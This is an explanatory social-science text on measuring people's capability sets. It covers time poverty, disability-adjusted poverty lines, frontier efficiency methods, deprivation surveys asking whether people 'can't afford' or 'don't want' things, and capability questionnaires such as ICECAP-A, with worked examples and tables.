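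To see how the calculation works, take two women, Ruth and Leila, who both earn £10 an hour after tax and have no other income. Ruth lives alone. Leila has a child who needs 60 hours of her care each week outside school. Both women need 60 hours for sleeping, eating and washing, and 10 hours for housework. The poverty line is £200 a week for Ruth and £280 for Leila and her child. If Leila works h hours a week, she has

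income = 10h

free time = 168 − 60 − 10 − 60 − h = 38 − h

Letting h run from 0 to 38 gives all the combinations open to her. Ruth's income is also 10h, but her free time is 98 − h, so at any income she can have 60 more free hours than Leila. To reach the poverty line, Ruth has to work 20 hours and Leila 28. The table compares these minimum weeks with the women's actual weeks.

| Hours per week | Ruth needs | Ruth spends | Leila needs | Leila spends |
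|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 20 | 60 | 28 | 28 |
| Housework | 10 | 23 | 10 | 10 |
| Childcare | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Sleeping, eating and washing | 60 | 75 | 60 | 60 |
| Left over | 78 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A time-use survey would record ten free hours a week for both Ruth and Leila. But Ruth could have had 78 without falling into poverty, while Leila could not have had more than ten.

Leila might do better by paying for childcare. Burchardt (2006), in *Modelling the capability to be free of time and income poverty*, used hypothetical workers to show how much this depends on wages. Suppose childcare costs £5 an hour, so each hour Leila works buys two hours of care. If she buys all 60 hours, she must work 30 more hours to pay for them, but her free time rises from 10 hours to 40. If childcare costs £10 an hour, the same as her wage, she gains no free time because each hour of work buys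 only one hour of care.

For some people, no week is feasible. If Leila earned £7 an hour and childcare also cost £7, she would have to work 40 hours to reach the poverty line, and she has only 38.

Burchardt looked for people in this position by simulating the ways respondents to the UK's Time Use Survey of 2000 could spend their week. The results are in the *annual report 2008* (2008) of CASE, a research centre on social exclusion at the London School of Economics. Only 2.4% of working-age people could not both meet their basic responsibilities and earn more than a low poverty line, however long they worked. But these people were concentrated in households with children, so 10% of children were affected. Among lone parents, the estimates ranged from 42% to 56%. Having few qualifications, having more or younger children, being single and being disabled were each independently associated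 with a small set.

In the same survey, people with higher incomes tended to have less free time, but the correlation was only −0.12. Anyone who works an extra hour for money gives up an hour of free time, but people also differ in the size of their sets, and those with large sets can have more of both. We therefore can't learn from comparisons with richer or poorer people what one person would have to give up for more income or free time.

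Burchardt also interviewed people who were struggling to find a workable week. One lone parent, Anthea, had left a relatively well-paid local authority job to become a childminder, so that she could look after her son while she earned. She worked up to 60 hours a week, was getting into debt, and was having to consider going back to her old job. The British government was then starting to require more lone parents to prepare for employment, which it considered the best solution to poverty. Burchardt objected that this policy ignored the time that paid work takes from them.

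### Discretionary time

Goodin, Mahmud Rice and colleagues (2008), in *Discretionary Time*, summarise a person's options in a single number, which is the time she would have left if she did only what she had to:

discretionary time = 168 − necessary paid work − necessary unpaid work − necessary personal care

In the example, Ruth has 78 hours of discretionary time and Leila has 10. The usual measure of free time subtracts the hours people actually spend on these activities. *The Time-Pressure Illusion* (Goodin, Rice and colleagues, 2005) compares this to calling a millionaire poor because she has spent all her money on fancy food and clothes.

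The difficulty is in deciding how much time is necessary. For paid work, Goodin and his co-authors use the hours a person would need to work to bring her household up to the poverty line, which they set at half the median income after adjusting for household size. Apart from travel and childcare costs, the version in Rice, Goodin and Parpo (2006), in *The Temporal Welfare State*, comes to

necessary hours = (poverty line × √n − other income) / wage

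for a household with n members and one earner. The square root allows for the fact that two people living together need less than twice the income of one. The formula also lets researchers express the effect of government policy in hours. For example, a benefit of £80 a week would cut Leila's necessary work from 28 hours to 20 and raise her discretionary time from 10 to 18.

There is no accepted poverty line for sleep or housework. In the 2005 article, Goodin and colleagues set the minimum at one standard deviation below the average time people spent. Australians of prime working age spent an average of 69.60 hours a week on personal care, with a standard deviation of 11.73, so the minimum was 57.87 hours. They calculated the minimum for unpaid work the same way, but separately for each household size. The table shows some of their estimates, which come from diaries that people kept for two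 days in 1992.

| Group | Actual free time (hours per week) | Discretionary time (hours per week) |
|---|---|---|
| Lone mothers | 32.7 | 61.0 |
| Mothers in two-earner couples | 32.5 | 73.0 |
| Childless women in two-earner couples | 34.6 | 92.4 |
| Childless men in two-earner couples | 35.0 | 97.0 |

The four groups have almost the same amount of free time, but the childless men could have 36 more hours than the lone mothers. Goodin and colleagues call the gap between the two columns the "time-pressure illusion". The name is a little unfair. *Is it really an illusion?* (2008), a chapter of the later book, explains that people who work long hours do have little time to spare, and that the illusion is that they have no alternative.

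Whether people can choose to work fewer hours depends partly on the labour market. The childless men worked an average of 51 hours a week but needed only 6.6 to reach the poverty line, and few employers would let them cut their hours that much. Goodin and colleagues checked that their data contained people at each relevant combination of wage and hours, and adjusted for the way hourly pay varies with hours worked. This shows that such jobs exist, but not that a particular engineer could get one, let alone that there would be enough of them if everyone applied.

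The minimums for housework and personal care raise a different problem because they are based on what people choose to do. If everyone in Australia started spending five more hours a week on sleep and grooming, the average would rise by five hours and so would the supposed minimum. Everyone's discretionary time would fall by five hours, even if they could still live as before. Goodin and colleagues want the minimum to reflect social standards, and it can be hard to defy a new standard of grooming. But we can't tell from the diaries alone whether a standard or a taste has changed.

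Two-day diaries also make the minimum for housework too low. Suppose everyone living alone did 14 hours of housework a week, but on different days. Some diaries would cover a busy day and others wouldn't, so the estimates would vary, and subtracting a standard deviation would give a minimum below 14 hours even though nobody managed with less. In the Australian data, people living alone did an average of 17.9 hours, with a standard deviation of 12.6, which gives a minimum of 5.3. Goodin and colleagues recognise that the diaries inflate the spread, but point out that about 16% of people would fall below the minimum whatever the spread. Some of those people, however, may have kept their diaries on quiet days.

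Rice and colleagues later switched to half the median for unpaid work. For personal care, half the median would allow only about five hours a day for eating, washing and sleeping, so they used 80% of the median, which looked more plausible.

The researchers divide a couple's necessary housework in proportion to how much each partner already does. In the 2005 article, a household of four needs 42.5 hours of housework. If the wife does three quarters of the housework, she is responsible for about 32 of these hours and her husband for 11. An equal division would give her another 11 hours of discretionary time. Those hours of housework are necessary for her if her husband refuses to do more, but they are partly her choice if she would rather do the work herself. The method counts them as necessary in both cases, so it doesn't entirely avoid the problem of telling constraints from preferences.

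More discretionary time isn't always better, either. *Discretionary Time* treats the freedom to choose how to spend one's hours as valuable in itself, but *Temporal Autonomy in a Laboring Society* argues that Goodin and his co-authors leave unclear whether people should maximize their discretionary time. A nurse who retrained as a tax adviser might need to work fewer hours to escape poverty, but she might hate the job.

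### The extra cost of disability

An impairment can shrink the set by taking up time. If Ruth needed an extra two hours a day to wash, dress and eat, her discretionary time would fall from 78 hours to 64. An impairment can also reduce her earnings, and it can mean that she needs more money to live as well as other people do, for example because she has to take taxis or keep the heating on.

Ordinary poverty statistics reflect the earnings disabled people lose but not their extra needs. In a 2005 book on Sen's approach, the economist Wiebke Kuklys estimated how much more income disabled people in the UK needed to reach the same standard of living as everyone else, and then counted the poor again. Statisticians already adjust income for household size, since a family of four needs more than a person living alone, and Kuklys adjusted it for disability in a similar way.

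The estimate requires some measure of the standard people have reached. Kuklys used how satisfied people said they were with their income. In a simple version of the method, the researcher fits the equation

S = α ln(y) − δd

where S is satisfaction, y is income, and d is 1 if someone in the household is disabled and 0 otherwise. The coefficient α measures how much satisfaction rises with income, and δ measures how much lower it is in a household with a disabled member at the same income. A household with a disabled member is then as satisfied as another household if its income is larger by a factor of exp(δ/α).

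If α is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the factor is exp(0.4), or about 1.49, so a disabled person needs £447 a week to be as satisfied as a non-disabled person on £300. To recount poverty, the researcher divides the income of each household with a disabled member by 1.49. A disabled person with £350 a week then has the equivalent of £235, so the adjustment moves them below a poverty line of £250.

Sen reported Kuklys's results in his 2009 book *The Idea of Justice*:

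| People in the UK | Share below the poverty line |
|---|---|
| Whole population, no adjustment | 17.9% |
| Families with a disabled member, no adjustment | 23.1% |
| Families with a disabled member, adjusted for extra needs | 47.4% |

Lower income accounts for 5.2 percentage points of the difference between families with a disabled member and the whole population. Allowing for the extra needs adds 24.3 points. If the adjustment is about right, conventional statistics missed most of the disadvantage.

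But reported satisfaction may distort the adjustment. Someone who has been disabled for years may have learned to expect less, in which case δ is too small and the method underestimates what she needs. If instead chronic pain makes people gloomier about everything, including their finances, they will report lower satisfaction even when their money goes as far as anyone else's, and δ will be too large. Researchers can avoid both problems by looking at what people own or do, but then they have to worry about differences in taste. A disabled man may not have a car because he spends the money on equipment, or because he has never liked driving.

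Converting a limitation into money also assumes that money can make up for it. Extra income will pay for taxis, but it won't make a theatre accessible or stop an employer from discriminating. Kuklys's figures measure how many people had too little income for their needs. A person above the adjusted poverty line may still be unable to do many things that other people can.

### The best results among similar people

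Frontier methods come from the study of firms. To estimate how much a factory could produce, economists look at the most productive factories with the same machines and workers. Their output defines the frontier, and a factory that makes half as much has an efficiency of 50%. In 2011, Martin Binder and Tom Broekel applied this idea to people in Great Britain. Income and other resources replace machines and workers, achieved functionings replace output, and "conversion efficiency" measures how well each person turns resources into functionings.

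Suppose five women have the same resources, and a researcher scores how much each gets out and about on a scale from 0 to 10. The scores are 8, 7, 6, 4 and 4. The best score is 8, so the two women who score 4 have a conversion efficiency of 50%. Binder and Broekel used a non-parametric method, so they did not have to assume a particular formula connecting resources and functionings.

The simplest version of the method is sensitive to exceptional people. Suppose a woman and nine of her ten peers score 6, while the tenth peer, a retired athlete, scores 10. The woman then appears to be only 60% efficient. Some researchers therefore draw a few peers at random, record the best score among them, and average the results over many draws. With three peers in each draw, the athlete appears in about 27% of draws if the researcher can pick the same person twice. The average best score is then 7.1, which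 raises the woman's efficiency to 85%. The estimate now depends less on one person, but the frontier is too low if the athlete's life really was open to everyone.

Another approach models luck and measurement error explicitly:

y = g(x) + v − u

Here g(x) is the best a person with resources x could normally achieve, v is random error that can raise or lower the result, and u is her shortfall, which is never negative. Because u can only lower results, it makes their distribution lopsided, which lets a researcher separate u from v. In 2020, Heath Henderson and Lendie Follett proposed a Bayesian model in this family for estimating capabilities. A Bayesian model starts from a stated range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows it using the data, so it can give a range for each person's capability along with a best guess.

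We can't tell from any of this why someone falls short. Suppose that, of the two women who scored 4, Clare likes staying in and Nadia has a husband who won't let her go out alone. The survey had no question about husbands, so both women have the same resources and the same shortfall in the data. A researcher who assumes that everyone could reach the frontier will conclude that both could score 8, which is wrong for Nadia. Treating the shortfall as poor conversion instead implies that neither could score more than 4, which is wrong for Clare.

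Economists can often treat a shortfall in a factory's output as waste because they assume its owners want to produce as much as they can. Assuming that people likewise want to go out as much as they can implies that staying at home is a failure.

As with Roemer's types, the result also depends on whom the researcher compares. In a village where custom forbids women to cycle, a study that compared women only with other women would find no cyclists. Every woman who walked as far as her neighbours would be on the frontier, and the results would not show the restriction. If the study included men, the women would fall below the frontier, but the method would classify them as inefficient.

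Frontier methods can also treat combinations that nobody has as feasible. Suppose one parent works full time and does no childcare, while another with the same resources does the reverse. Many versions of the method assume that a mixture is feasible too, so that either parent could do half of each. That may be false if there are no part-time jobs nearby.

### Which limits count as fixed

Before computing a person's options, a researcher has to decide what that person could change. Burchardt took past decisions as given, along with transport, the job market, social norms and public policy. In the model, a woman with children has to care for them, even if she could have made different choices earlier in life. This is a sensible way to find out what people can do now, and it matches the usual practice in measuring income poverty, where researchers don't consider whether a poor person could have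 worked harder at school.

The choice makes a large difference to the answer. At a wage of £10 an hour, and without paying for childcare, Leila can have ten free hours a week and stay out of poverty. If she could train for a job that paid £20, she would need to work only 14 hours and could have 24 free. If the child's father could take over 20 hours of care, she could have 30 free hours without changing jobs. Training takes years, and Burchardt notes that some people are trapped because they have no time to study for better-paid work. The extra care depends on the father's choice.

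Social norms are harder to classify. Leila could have 40 free hours by buying 60 hours of childcare at £5 an hour, but she would then hardly look after her child herself. Burchardt's model allows for norms about how much care a parent may hand over to others, and these norms vary a great deal. If a researcher ignores them, Leila's capability set will include a week that she may consider unthinkable. But building them into the model treats her neighbours' disapproval as a limit as strict as the number of hours in a day.

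These methods also assume that everyone in a group converts resources in the same way. Suppose disabled people need 1.5 times the usual income on average, but half need only 1.1 times as much and the other half need 1.9 times. A researcher who applied the average to everyone would count all disabled people with incomes of 1.3 times the poverty line as poor, although half of them were not. At 1.6 times the poverty line, the researcher would count none of them as poor, although half of them were. More detailed groups would reduce these errors, but surveys rarely record enough about people's impairments, homes and neighbourhoods to remove them.

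Even correct totals leave out when the hours fall. Leila's ten free hours may all come after her child has gone to bed, when she can't leave the house. She would then have free time and an income above the poverty line but still couldn't go out in the evening.

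## Asking people why they go without

An interviewer could discover Leila's problem by asking why she never goes out in the evening. *Poor Britain* (Mack and Lansley, 1985) reports a national survey that asked questions of this kind. In February 1983, interviewers went through a list of 35 items and activities with 1,174 people in Great Britain. The list included a warm coat, a week's holiday each year and a night out once a fortnight. If people didn't have something, the interviewers asked whether they couldn't afford it or didn't want it.

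Mack and Lansley called a lack "enforced" if the person couldn't afford the item. They defined deprivation as an enforced lack of necessities, which were the 26 items that most of the public thought everyone should have. For some of these, the follow-up question greatly reduced the number of people counted as deprived. Of all the people surveyed, 18% didn't eat two hot meals a day, but only 4% said they couldn't afford them, while 14% didn't want them. The question mattered less for annual holidays, which about 30% went without. 23% couldn't afford one and 7% didn't want one.

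The survey asked about a night out in the same way, although the public didn't consider it a necessity. In the table, the share who had one is 100% minus the shares who gave the other two answers.

| Income group | Had a night out once a fortnight | Couldn't afford it | Didn't want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest tenth | 44% | 34% | 22% |
| Middle tenth | 54% | 20% | 26% |
| Richest tenth | 69% | 3% | 28% |

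If we take the answers at face value and ignore obstacles other than money, everyone who didn't say "can't afford" was able to go out. The share who were able (r) is 66% in the poorest tenth, 80% in the middle and 97% in the richest. The share of those who were able and did go out (p) is 67%, 68% and 71%. So poor people were nearly as keen to go out as rich people, and most of the difference in the share who went out came from money.

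However, each person gave only one answer. A man who dislikes pubs and has no money may say that he doesn't want a night out, even though he couldn't have had one. If we believe everyone who said "can't afford" but allow for people like him, the share of the poorest tenth who could go out is between 44% and 66%. Without the follow-up question, the range would have been 44% to 100%. In the richest tenth the range is 69% to 97%, so even the lowest estimate for the rich is above the highest for the poor. But each tenth contained only about 120 people, so a gap as small as three points could easily be due to chance.

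Mack and Lansley also checked the "can't afford" answers against income, since a well-off family might say it can't afford a holiday because it has the Bahamas in mind. They found that 49% of the poorest tenth said they couldn't afford a holiday, compared with 17% of the middle tenth and 7% of the richest. For three of the necessities, including public transport and a garden, the link with income was not statistically significant, so Mack and Lansley left those three out of their measure of deprivation.

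### Enforced lack in official surveys

Large surveys in Britain and the European Union now ask whether people want things they cannot afford. The EU's annual survey of income and living conditions, for example, asks households whether they replace worn-out furniture. It allows three answers:

- Yes
- No, because the household cannot afford it
- No, for other reasons

Going without an item adds to the deprivation score only if the person can't afford it, which is called an enforced lack. According to Eurostat's *Living conditions in Europe* (2025), the EU counts people as severely deprived if they have an enforced lack of at least seven of 13 items. Six items concern the individual, such as two pairs of properly fitting shoes, a regular leisure activity, and a drink or meal with friends or family at least once a month. The other seven concern the household and include a car, a warm home and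 being able to meet an unexpected expense. *Improving the measurement of material deprivation at EU level* describes an earlier version that used nine items and a threshold of four.

By the current measure, 6.4% of the EU's population, or about 27.5 million people, was severely deprived in 2024. The rate ranged from 1.8% in Slovenia to 17.2% in Romania.

Eurostat's *Severe material and social deprivation rate* gives not wanting or not needing an item as examples of "other reasons". But a wheelchair user who can't get into the café where her friends meet would also have to choose this answer, as would a woman whose husband won't let her go out. Both count the same as someone who prefers to stay at home. This is defensible in a measure of poverty, but as a measure of capability, the score misses any inability that isn't financial.

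Britain's Department for Work and Pensions commissioned *Understanding older people's experiences of poverty and material deprivation* (Dominy and Kempson, 2006), and later used a longer list of reasons in its questions for pensioners, including ill health and having no one to help. Suppose that, of 100 pensioners who never go out, 15 can't afford to, 20 are too ill, 10 have no one to go with and 55 don't want to. A survey that asked only about money would count 15 people as unable to go out, while one that used the longer list would count 45. The government could also see from the longer list that a higher pension would help only a third of those 45.

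The EU survey's *Methodological Guidelines and Description of EU-SILC Target Variables* include one question on whether people had an unmet need for medical examination or treatment, and another on the main reason. Some of the possible reasons, such as cost and waiting lists, are clearly constraints, but others are harder to classify, such as fear of doctors or wanting to see whether the problem would get better by itself. Waiting to see may reflect a constraint as well as a choice, since a builder who loses a day's pay for each appointment has more reason to wait than someone on a salary. An operation that a man is too afraid to have may be, in Dagsvik's terms, objectively but not effectively available to him.

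Recording only the main reason also hides secondary obstacles. Suppose 40 people say they went without treatment mainly because of the cost. If half of them would also have faced a waiting list of several years, making treatment free would help only 20 of them soon. People also have to recognise a need before they can report that it is unmet. A woman who thinks constant back pain is normal at her age may say that she needed no treatment, so the interviewer will never ask her for a reason.

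### When people say they don't want something

Her answer shows an adaptive preference, meaning that she has come to want only what she believes she can have. If poor people adapt in this way, a survey that asks them why they go without will classify some of the most deprived as having chosen freely. The sociologist Peter Townsend, who pioneered this kind of survey in Britain, had counted everyone who lacked an item, whatever the reason.

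Mack and Lansley reasoned that if "don't want" usually meant "can't have", mostly poor people would say it. For most of the 26 necessities, they found no significant relationship between income and saying "don't want". Poorer people were significantly more likely to say they didn't want seven of the items, including holidays and hobbies, while richer people were more likely to say they didn't want two hot meals a day.

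This is fairly good evidence that many of the answers reflected taste, but people with different incomes can give the same answer for different reasons. A rich man may skip a hot lunch because he has a large dinner. Tricia, a mother whom Mack and Lansley interviewed, had cut back on food to buy toys for her children. She had become so used to one meal a day that she no longer wanted more, and she was having dizzy spells.

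Older people's answers were the hardest to interpret. The table compares pensioners with families with children under 16. Both groups received supplementary benefit, then the state's minimum income.

| Households on supplementary benefit | Pensioners | Families |
|---|---|---|
| Couldn't afford three or more necessities | 37% | 60% |
| Lacked three or more necessities for any reason | 73% | 76% |

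Families seem much more deprived than pensioners if we count only what people said they couldn't afford, but the gap almost disappears if we count everything they lacked. Mack and Lansley thought that pensioners partly needed less and partly expected less. Both were true of Ernie, a 79-year-old who had meals delivered three days a week and saved half of each for the next day. He had a small appetite, but he was also trying to save money, and he was losing weight.

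If we accept the "can't afford" answers, the share of these pensioners with an enforced lack of three or more necessities must be between 37% and 73%. The exact share depends on how many of them were like Ernie. Mack and Lansley reached a similar conclusion about low-income households without pensioners, though the range was much narrower, from 37% to 47%.

The same uncertainty affects the EU's figures. People aged 65 and over had the lowest rate of severe deprivation in 2024, at 5.1%, compared with 6.4% for adults under 65. Older people may really be better off, since many have savings and bought their furniture before they retired. But a few adapted answers can also lower the rate substantially, because people count as deprived only if they reach the threshold. Suppose a man can't afford eight of the 13 items, and there is a one-in-five chance, independently for each item, that he gives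 another reason. The probability that he still reports at least seven as unaffordable is

0.8⁸ + 8 × 0.2 × 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.50

So the measure would miss about half of the people in his position.

McKay (2004), in *Poverty or preference*, used two British surveys from 1999 to argue that social groups differ in how readily they attribute going without to choice. Hick (2013), in *Poverty, preference or pensioners?*, summarises the criticism that older people were more likely than younger people to say they didn't want what they lacked, despite having lower incomes. This meant that the survey, in effect, counted people as poor only if they felt poor.

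McKay also argued that the question can exaggerate poverty. Families who said they couldn't afford two or more necessities always had some things that the public did not consider necessary, and often had many. McKay thought they went without necessities because they preferred to buy other things.

Mack and Lansley's data show why people could draw opposite conclusions from this pattern. They looked at six less essential items, including a car, a telephone and a night out. Of the adults who couldn't afford two or more necessities, 87% also couldn't afford at least one of the six, which doesn't suggest extravagance. But only 2% couldn't afford any of the six. Some of the items people did have were cheap, such as a dressing gown, and they had acquired others when they were better off. Mavis Long, an unemployed woman of 58, couldn't heat her house properly but kept a car she had bought nine years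 earlier, which she needed to visit her mother in hospital.

The survey covered each item separately, but a household has to pay for all of them from the same budget. If a woman can afford to run a car or heat her house, but not both, and she keeps the car, she can truthfully say she can't afford the heating. McKay would be right that she could have had it. But her capability set doesn't include having both a car and a warm house, as most of her neighbours do. Her position is like that of the single parent who could take a job or care for the children, and neither "can't afford" nor "don't want" fully describes it.

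### Attempts to correct the answers

The simplest correction is to go back to Townsend's method and count everything people lack. McKay found that this gave equally reliable results but was open to similar criticisms. It also treats the lack of a weekly roast as deprivation, even for vegetarians.

Hick compared the two methods using the British Household Panel Survey. Counting only enforced lack produced a more reliable index, which also agreed better with people's own sense of being deprived and with most of the more objective signs of deprivation. It agreed less well with ill health and, in one of two tests, with income, partly because people in poor health or on low incomes tended to be older. These results support using the follow-up question for the population as a whole. But someone who has lowered her expectations may say both that she doesn't want a holiday and that she doesn't feel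 deprived, so her two answers can agree even if neither is a good guide to her options.

Another approach is to disregard small numbers of missing items. Rich people can afford all the necessities, so the number they go without suggests how many people might go without by taste alone. Only 4% of the richest tenth chose to go without three or more, compared with 14% of the poorest tenth. If tastes were the same at every income, the difference of about ten points would need another explanation. Poverty can't fully explain it, because the figure was even higher, at 18%, in the fourth-poorest tenth.

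Following people over time could provide better evidence. Someone who loses her job may at first say she can't afford a holiday. If two years later she says she doesn't want one, and her income hasn't recovered, she has probably adapted. Crettaz and Suter (2013) looked for such downward adaptation in a Swiss panel survey from 2006 to 2010. Kelly's *Subjective Well-being and the Measurement of Poverty* (2014) lists them, along with McKay and the sociologist Björn Halleröd, among those who have criticised the enforced-lack question on grounds similar to adaptive preference.

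### Who is out of work by choice?

A researcher can check people's answers against their circumstances rather than rely on the answers alone. Burchardt and Le Grand (2002), in *Constraint and Opportunity*, did this for people of working age without jobs, including students, carers and early retirees. The study used interviews with about 2,800 men and 3,000 women from the 1998–99 round of the British Household Panel Survey.

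They began by assuming that everyone without a job had chosen not to work. They then added possible constraints in layers, starting with those that people have least control over, and estimated each person's probability of having a job:

Pr(job) = Φ(β₀ + β₁L₁ + β₂L₂ + β₃L₃ + β₄L₄)

Each L stands for the circumstances in one layer, each β for their estimated effects, and Φ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Burchardt and Le Grand provisionally classed people without a job as out of work by choice if their probability of working was at least average for their sex. The table shows how the share of jobless people in this class fell as the model included more layers. The percentages come from Burchardt and Le Grand's rounded figures.

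| Constraints allowed for | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Age, ethnicity and parents' social class | 35% | 50% |
| Also health | 25% | 47% |
| Also education and work history | 20% | 31% |
| Also local unemployment, housing and family | 20% | 25% |

Adding layers is like adding circumstances to Roemer's types, which makes the types narrower. With only the first layer, 43% of the men supposedly out of work by choice were disabled, so the model was missing something important. With all four layers, only 5% of them were disabled and 82% owned their homes.

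Burchardt and Le Grand then started from the opposite assumption, that nobody was out of work by choice. They reclassified people who were in full-time education or who said they wouldn't like a regular job, even for a few hours a week. They made an exception for anyone who said this but was disabled, mentally ill or caring for someone full time, since these people might have given up hope of working. The next table combines the two methods.

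| Share of jobless people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Good chance of a job, and studying or didn't want one | 8% | 13% |
| Good chance of a job, but not classed as choosing to be without one | 9% | 11% |
| Poor chance of a job, and studying or didn't want one | 31% | 29% |
| Poor chance of a job, and not classed as choosing to be without one | 52% | 47% |

Only the people in the first row were clearly out of work by choice. Those in the second row might have exaggerated their wish to work, but more likely they had been unlucky or faced an obstacle the survey didn't record. Of the men in that row, 66% had looked for a job in the previous four weeks, compared with 26% of the men in the last row.

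The figures of 8% and 13% depend on where Burchardt and Le Grand drew the line between a good chance of working and a poor one. About 80% of the men in the survey had jobs, so a man with a 75% chance of working counted as constrained. Using work history may also make tastes look like constraints. A woman who has never wanted a job will have spent few years in one, so the model will give her a poor chance of working. Burchardt and Le Grand acknowledge that they couldn't observe people's disposition to work.

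The people in the third row are the hardest to describe with a single reason. A former miner with damaged lungs may have settled happily into early retirement and can truthfully tell an interviewer that he doesn't want a job, but he also couldn't get one. If the government improved his chances of finding work, he would have more options but would probably go on doing what he does now.

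## Asking people what they are able to do

Capability questionnaires ask people what they are able to do or have, whether or not they do it or want it. The former miner could have said both that he couldn't get a job and that he didn't want one, if he had been asked about each separately. With these questionnaires, researchers don't have to infer people's options from their behaviour, but they have to rely on people to understand the questions and know the answers.

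### From "I have" to "I am able to have"

Questions about capability are worded only slightly differently from those in an ordinary survey. Karimi, Brazier and Basarir (2016), in *The Capability Approach*, collected examples from the main questionnaires in health research. The table shows some of these examples, each beside the question about functioning that it replaces.

| Questionnaire | Item about capability | The same item about functioning |
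|---|---|---|
| ICECAP-A | I am able to feel settled and secure in all areas of my life | I feel settled and secure in all areas of my life |
| ICECAP-A | I can have a lot of love, friendship and support | I have a lot of love, friendship and support |
| OxCAP-MH | I am able to influence decisions affecting my local area | I influence decisions affecting my local area |
| OCAP-18 | I am free to decide for myself how to live my life | I decide for myself how to live my life |

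Health economists designed ICECAP-A to help judge whether treatments and services for adults are worth their cost. It has five questions, on stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment, each with four possible answers. For stability, people choose whether they can feel settled in all, many, a few or no areas of their life. A formula based on the views of the UK public turns the five answers into a score between 0 (no capability) and 1 (full capability). Related versions cover older people (ICECAP-O) and people near the end of life (ICECAP-SCM). According to *Assessing the validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure for adults with depression* (Mitchell, Al-Janabi and colleagues, 2017), the body that advises the health service in England and Wales on value for money had by then recommended ICECAP-O for evaluating services whose benefits go beyond health.

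In ICECAP-O, the best answer about attachment is "I can have all of the love and friendship that I want". Because of the words "that I want", the answer still depends partly on the respondent's tastes. A lonely widower who has stopped wanting company could truthfully choose this answer, and so could a man with a dozen close friends.

The OxCAP-MH questionnaire has 16 items, each with five possible answers. Judit Simon and colleagues developed it alongside an Oxford-led trial of community treatment orders. These orders require some people with severe mental illness to accept supervision after they leave hospital. Because an order restricts what a patient may do, a measure of symptoms alone could miss one of its main effects. Not all the items concern ability. In one, respondents rate how likely they think they are to experience discrimination, which is a prediction about what other people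 will do.

Both OxCAP-MH and OCAP-18, a questionnaire for public health, grew out of an earlier survey by the economist Paul Anand, who worked at the Open University and was also an associate of Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre. Anand, Hunter and colleagues (2009), in *The Development of Capability Indicators*, started from Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that she considers essential to a good life, such as bodily health, affiliation and play. They looked for matching questions in the British Household Panel Survey and wrote new ones where it had none, which was the case for most of the list. They then estimated

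S = a + Σ bᵢcᵢ + Σ dⱼzⱼ

where S is how satisfied a person is with her life, each c is her answer to one capability question, and each z is a personal characteristic, including her personality. Capabilities from many areas of life turned out to be related to satisfaction. Anand and colleagues concluded that ordinary household surveys can measure capability.

The relationship with satisfaction is weak evidence for that conclusion, because we would expect to find it even if people had reported what they do and not what they could do. Some of the questions also concern functionings. Al-Janabi (2017), in *Do capability and functioning differ?*, points out that the survey uses having been assaulted as a sign of whether someone is able to avoid bodily harm. This is reasonable, because almost nobody wants to be assaulted. But the survey also uses whether people use their imagination as a sign of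 their capability for reasoning, and many people could do so more but spend their time on other things.

### Does she need permission?

Questions about permission are more concrete. *Women's Freedom of Movement*, a survey measure in the EMERGE collection at the University of California San Diego, has three questions on whether a woman has to get permission from her husband or a senior family member to go to the local market, the health centre and the community centre. She scores one point for each "no". The questions come from a 2003 study of women's autonomy and child survival in Asia, and researchers have tested them in India, Malaysia and the Philippines.

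Suppose Amina walks to the market every morning but needs her husband's permission each time. Sunita could go without asking anyone, but she never does because her sister likes shopping and does it for both of them. A record of trips would make Amina look freer, while asking the women whether they need permission to go would make Sunita look freer.

A woman who has to ask permission may still be able to go. If Amina's husband always agrees, going to the market is in her capability set, although the opportunity is less robust than Sunita's because he could change his mind. A woman who needs nobody's permission would get the highest score even if she couldn't get to the market because it was ten miles away and there was no bus.

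Jessica Heckert and Emily Myers of the International Food Policy Research Institute make a similar criticism in CGIAR's *Freedom of movement and its importance for women*. They define freedom of movement as being able to leave home and return at will without suffering for it. Most of the surveys they reviewed asked only about husbands and relatives, and only about places where a traditional "good" wife would go. Nearly all of them questioned only women, so researchers couldn't tell which obstacles men also faced. Heckert and Myers propose asking both sexes whether anything has prevented them from going to a particular place and, if so, what.

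Researchers asked vegetable growers in Malawi, and households in Benin where women processed farm products, what they were able to do. In the Malawian sample, almost half of the women said something had prevented them from going to their own fields in the past year, and nearly a third said the same about nearby markets. Men also reported obstacles, but fewer for most destinations.

These figures cover only people who had wanted to go. A woman who knows that her husband would refuse, and has stopped thinking about the market, may answer that nothing has prevented her. The share of people who report an obstacle is therefore a lower bound on the share who couldn't go, just as the share who went is a lower bound on the share who could. Using both bounds can narrow the range for the share who could go. If 40 of 100 women went to the market, 25 wanted to but couldn't, and 35 didn't want to, then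 between 40 and 75 were able to go. An interviewer could try to narrow this range further by asking the 35 what would have happened if they had wanted to go.

### Do people understand the question?

"Can you have a lot of love?" may be harder to understand than "Could you go to the market?" To find out how people interpret such questions, Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues (2013), in *Can capabilities be self-reported?*, interviewed 34 people in the UK, chosen to vary in age, health and income. Participants practised thinking aloud, for instance by counting the windows in their home, and then thought aloud while filling in ICECAP-A and EQ-5D, a standard health questionnaire. Four researchers checked the transcripts for errors and for "struggles", where someone found a question hard but eventually gave a suitable answer.

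| | ICECAP-A | EQ-5D |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 170 | 204 |
| Errors | 6 (3.5%) | 12 (5.9%) |
| Struggles | 10 (5.9%) | 3 (1.5%) |

By this count, people managed the capability questions about as well as the health questions. Several clearly grasped the distinction between capability and functioning. One woman said she could have a lot of love and friendship, and later explained that she was choosy about company and didn't always want it. A man who could cook and iron said he could be fully independent, though he would have hated having to be.

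Other participants had trouble with the word "can". One man wondered whether he was supposed to decide if he was worthy of love, gave up, and reported how much love he had. Al-Janabi and colleagues also found that many participants read the questions as about their functioning. This misreading matters more than the low error rate, because someone can make it without showing any sign of difficulty.

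Even those who thought about capability differed in what they took as given. Some considered what was under their control now, while others considered their potential, which usually gives a higher answer because more can change over a longer period. Some saw their family as a limit on their independence, while others saw family life as something they had chosen. In Nussbaum's terms, a mother with the skills and confidence to live independently has the internal capability to do so, but she has the combined capability only if her circumstances also allow it. Sen's capability set depends on circumstances, so it is closer to combined capability, but ICECAP-A doesn't specify which kind people should report.

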